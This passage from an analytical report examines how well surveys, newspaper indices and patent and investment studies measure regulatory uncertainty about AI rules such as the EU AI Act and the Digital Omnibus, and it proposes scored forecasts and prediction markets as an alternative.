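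The estimates also call for caution because the first instrument is based on about six months of data. Their uncertainty bands are 68% bands, which are much narrower than the usual 90% or 95%. Reyes left interest rates and inflation out of the model. The index climbed from late 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, so some of the effects the model attributes to AI may come from higher borrowing costs.

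Even if the estimates are right, they provide little information about regulation. Reyes mainly attributes lower wages to workers bargaining less hard when they fear automation, and the brief states that the effect does not come mainly from firms postponing hiring or investment. The model includes no investment series or European data.

### Studies of AI rules themselves

No study seems to have tested whether a measure of uncertainty about AI rules predicts adoption, product launches, start-up funding or investment under the EU AI Act or American state laws. Shen's work on share prices after President Biden's order comes closest, but it grouped companies by how much they talked about AI. Other researchers compare outcomes before and after an official date, which measures the combined effect of regulatory burden, uncertainty and everything else that changed.

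*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, finds that companies with a larger presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher stock returns when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulation helps a company handle the new rules. If so, the same announcement can hurt some companies and give others a competitive advantage, and a single index of worry cannot distinguish between them.

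Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used 4.7 million patent applications to look for a fall in European innovation. Between 2016–20 and 2021, core AI patents from the EU grew by 98%, compared with 79% for the United States. They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its earlier record. The EU's share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the mix's, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

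This test covers only one year after the proposal, and the Act did not enter into force until 2024. EU spending on AI research and chips grew at the same time, as Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge. Patents could also rise while fewer people start AI companies.

Their study includes the closest thing to an early indicator, a running count of named EU policy documents, 17 of them on AI. For privacy technology, the count explained patenting much better than the date the GDPR took effect. They conclude that inventors respond to years of policy signals rather than a legal deadline. That is plausible, and would mean effects begin long before official dates. But a running count can only rise, and patents rose too, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The count also measures how active policymakers were rather than how uncertain anyone felt.

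The GDPR provides a longer record. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* compares industries that use more and less data, in Europe and the United States, before and after the regulation. In exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the others. An effect this large would be worth predicting, but the design cannot separate the effect of doubt about the GDPR from that of the cost of complying with it.

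In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) review the research and argue that uncertainty deters innovation more consistently than rules do. One of their best examples is that the first company to introduce a new kind of medical device in the United States spends about a third longer in approval than later companies, and the gap shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Other examples, including a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, are less relevant. Their claim of consistency is also hard to reconcile with Sinclair and Xie's one-month effect.

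### Whether legal doubt explains Europe's lag

The EU's figures give little support for the idea that legal doubt is the main reason for Europe's slower adoption of AI. Among firms that had considered AI but were not using it in 2025, about 70% cited a lack of expertise and 54% cited unclear legal consequences. If legal doubt were the main reason, a measure of it ought to predict where adoption will be low.

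The firms that cited legal doubt made up about 6% of all firms. If all of them had adopted AI once the law was clear, the share using AI would have risen from 20% to 26%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because most of these firms also gave other reasons. It could be larger if legal doubt stops many firms from considering AI, which the survey cannot measure.

Differences between countries support the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, an opinion article, reports that 42% of firms use AI in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both. Any differences in national regulators and advice are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

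The article also cites an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms, in which 50% named a lack of skills as a barrier, 40% maintenance costs, 32% hardware and 26% difficulty understanding digital regulation. It calls skills the "primary barrier" for half of the firms, but the shares add up to 148%, so firms could evidently choose several answers.

Funding is another explanation. According to the OECD figures in the article, American firms received about 194 billion dollars of AI venture capital in 2025, while EU firms received 15.8 billion. *Limited capital?* also describes Europe as having strong research and many start-ups but only a modest share of the funding.

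Tomić and Dragičević tried to divide the gap between EU and American research spending among its causes, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Regulatory strictness explained 1.7% of the gap, with an uncertainty range of −4.0% to 9.7%. Industry mix, fragmented capital markets and public research funding each explained 34% to 51%. These numbers are rough, since the shares of all six causes add up to about 155%. The measure of strictness covers product markets in general, and almost all of the data predate the AI Act. Still, the results are evidence against regulation having been the main cause of the gap over the last two decades.

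### Why the instruments react late

The annual EU survey is too slow to warn of anything that happens within a year. The 2026 results, for example, are due about five months after the Omnibus settled the dates.

Newspaper indices are faster, but journalists mostly write about uncertainty after something has happened. The AIU index peaked in the months of a model release or an executive order, not in the months before. An index that jumps on the day of an announcement cannot predict the announcement, but it could still predict what firms do later, such as cutting investment the following year.

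There are also few events to learn from. The United States and the EU have made about nine major changes to AI rules since October 2023, and some surprised no one. Researchers could add events by including every American state, but a bill in one state may not matter to firms in another, so each state would need its own measure.

A warning can also appear false because the government acted on it. If a survey shows that companies plan to withhold products, and the government responds with clear guidance, the companies may release them after all. An analyst who later compares the warning with the outcome will count it as a false alarm. Correcting this error would require a comparison with places where the government did nothing.

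### Survey figures in political argument

Advocates cite uncertainty in support of very different policies. The FII Institute uses figures on it to argue against the AI Act. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, by contrast, warn that the American order against state AI laws may create uncertainty that harms innovation. The ICC uses its estimate to call for predictable policy. A finding that firms are uncertain does not show whether the remedy is to keep a rule, explain it, delay it or repeal it.

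Like Deloitte's 47%, these figures can change as people repeat them. The FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third removed features to comply. The Next Web, apparently drawing on the same survey, writes that developers report delays "in nearly six in ten cases" because of the Act, which describes a share of launches rather than a share of developers. If every developer made ten launches and 60% of developers delayed one each, 6% of launches would be delayed.

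Lobbying with such surveys began before the Act was final. ActuIA, an AI news site, reported on a survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture capital funds whose organisers shared the data with members of the European Parliament. Only 65% of the start-ups were familiar with the proposed law before the survey, so the others' concerns about its effects may have depended heavily on how the questionnaire described it.

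The Digital Omnibus is the clearest case of a government acting on such complaints. According to The Next Web, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 aimed to cut the compliance burden by 25% for all firms and 35% for smaller ones by 2029. It also extended simplified duties to firms with up to 750 employees and 150 million euros in turnover. Both measures address the burden of compliance, so they do little for a firm that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk and therefore whether the duties apply to it.

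A columnist in The Next Web writes that the Commission "has clearly read the same survey data", but this is a guess about its motives. The survey evidence supports guidance better than it supports the delay. It shows that many firms find the legal position unclear and that small firms want practical help. It does not show that firms were unsure of the original dates, which had been public since 2024, and the proposal itself put those dates in doubt for eight months. The best argument for the delay is that it gives the Commission time to finish its guidelines before the duties apply.

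If governments began using a survey percentage to decide when to delay laws, the percentage would soon become less reliable, because every firm that wanted a delay would have a reason to report uncertainty.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts of the rules themselves avoid several of these problems, because each forecast gives a probability and a date and can later be checked against events. People submit probabilities directly on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. On prediction markets, they trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%.

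The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In the table, the outcomes are real but the forecasts are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Score | Forecaster B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US Senate keep the moratorium on state AI laws? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
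| Will the Omnibus be in force before 2 August 2026? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the high-risk guidelines be final when the Omnibus appears? | No | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.22 |

Forecaster B was much closer on two questions but did worse overall, because the score punishes confident mistakes heavily.

An analyst can score an uncertainty index in the same way by turning its alarms into probabilities. In the example of 120 months, an event followed a third of the alarms and about 2% of the other months. Using those two probabilities as forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.039. Forecasting the overall rate of 5% every month would give 0.048, so the index reduces the error by about 19%. The gain in new months would be smaller, because these probabilities come from the same months they are scored on. Publishers of newspaper indices could run this test on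 later months and report the result.

Forecasts update as soon as news arrives, so a prediction market on whether the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 could have moved when officials first hinted at a delay, months before the formal proposal. That would have helped a company plan its compliance budget more than learning that 53.6% of a group of firms had found the law unclear the previous spring.

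Prediction markets have weaknesses of their own. Few people may trade on an obscure EU deadline, and then a single trader can set the price. A company that wanted a delay to look likely could buy contracts to push the price up, although other traders would profit by correcting it. Market prices could also imply a 95% chance of a delay while most small companies did not expect one. The useful finding would then be the gap between the forecast and a survey of those companies.

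Forecasts could also cover what firms will do. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a particular developer will release its next model in the EU within a month of its American release, first assuming that the duties apply on time and then assuming that they are delayed. If they answered 50% and 80%, they would think a release within a month was 30 percentage points more likely with a delay. That difference would not cleanly measure the delay's effect, because lawmakers are more likely to postpone the duties when developers are already threatening to stay away.
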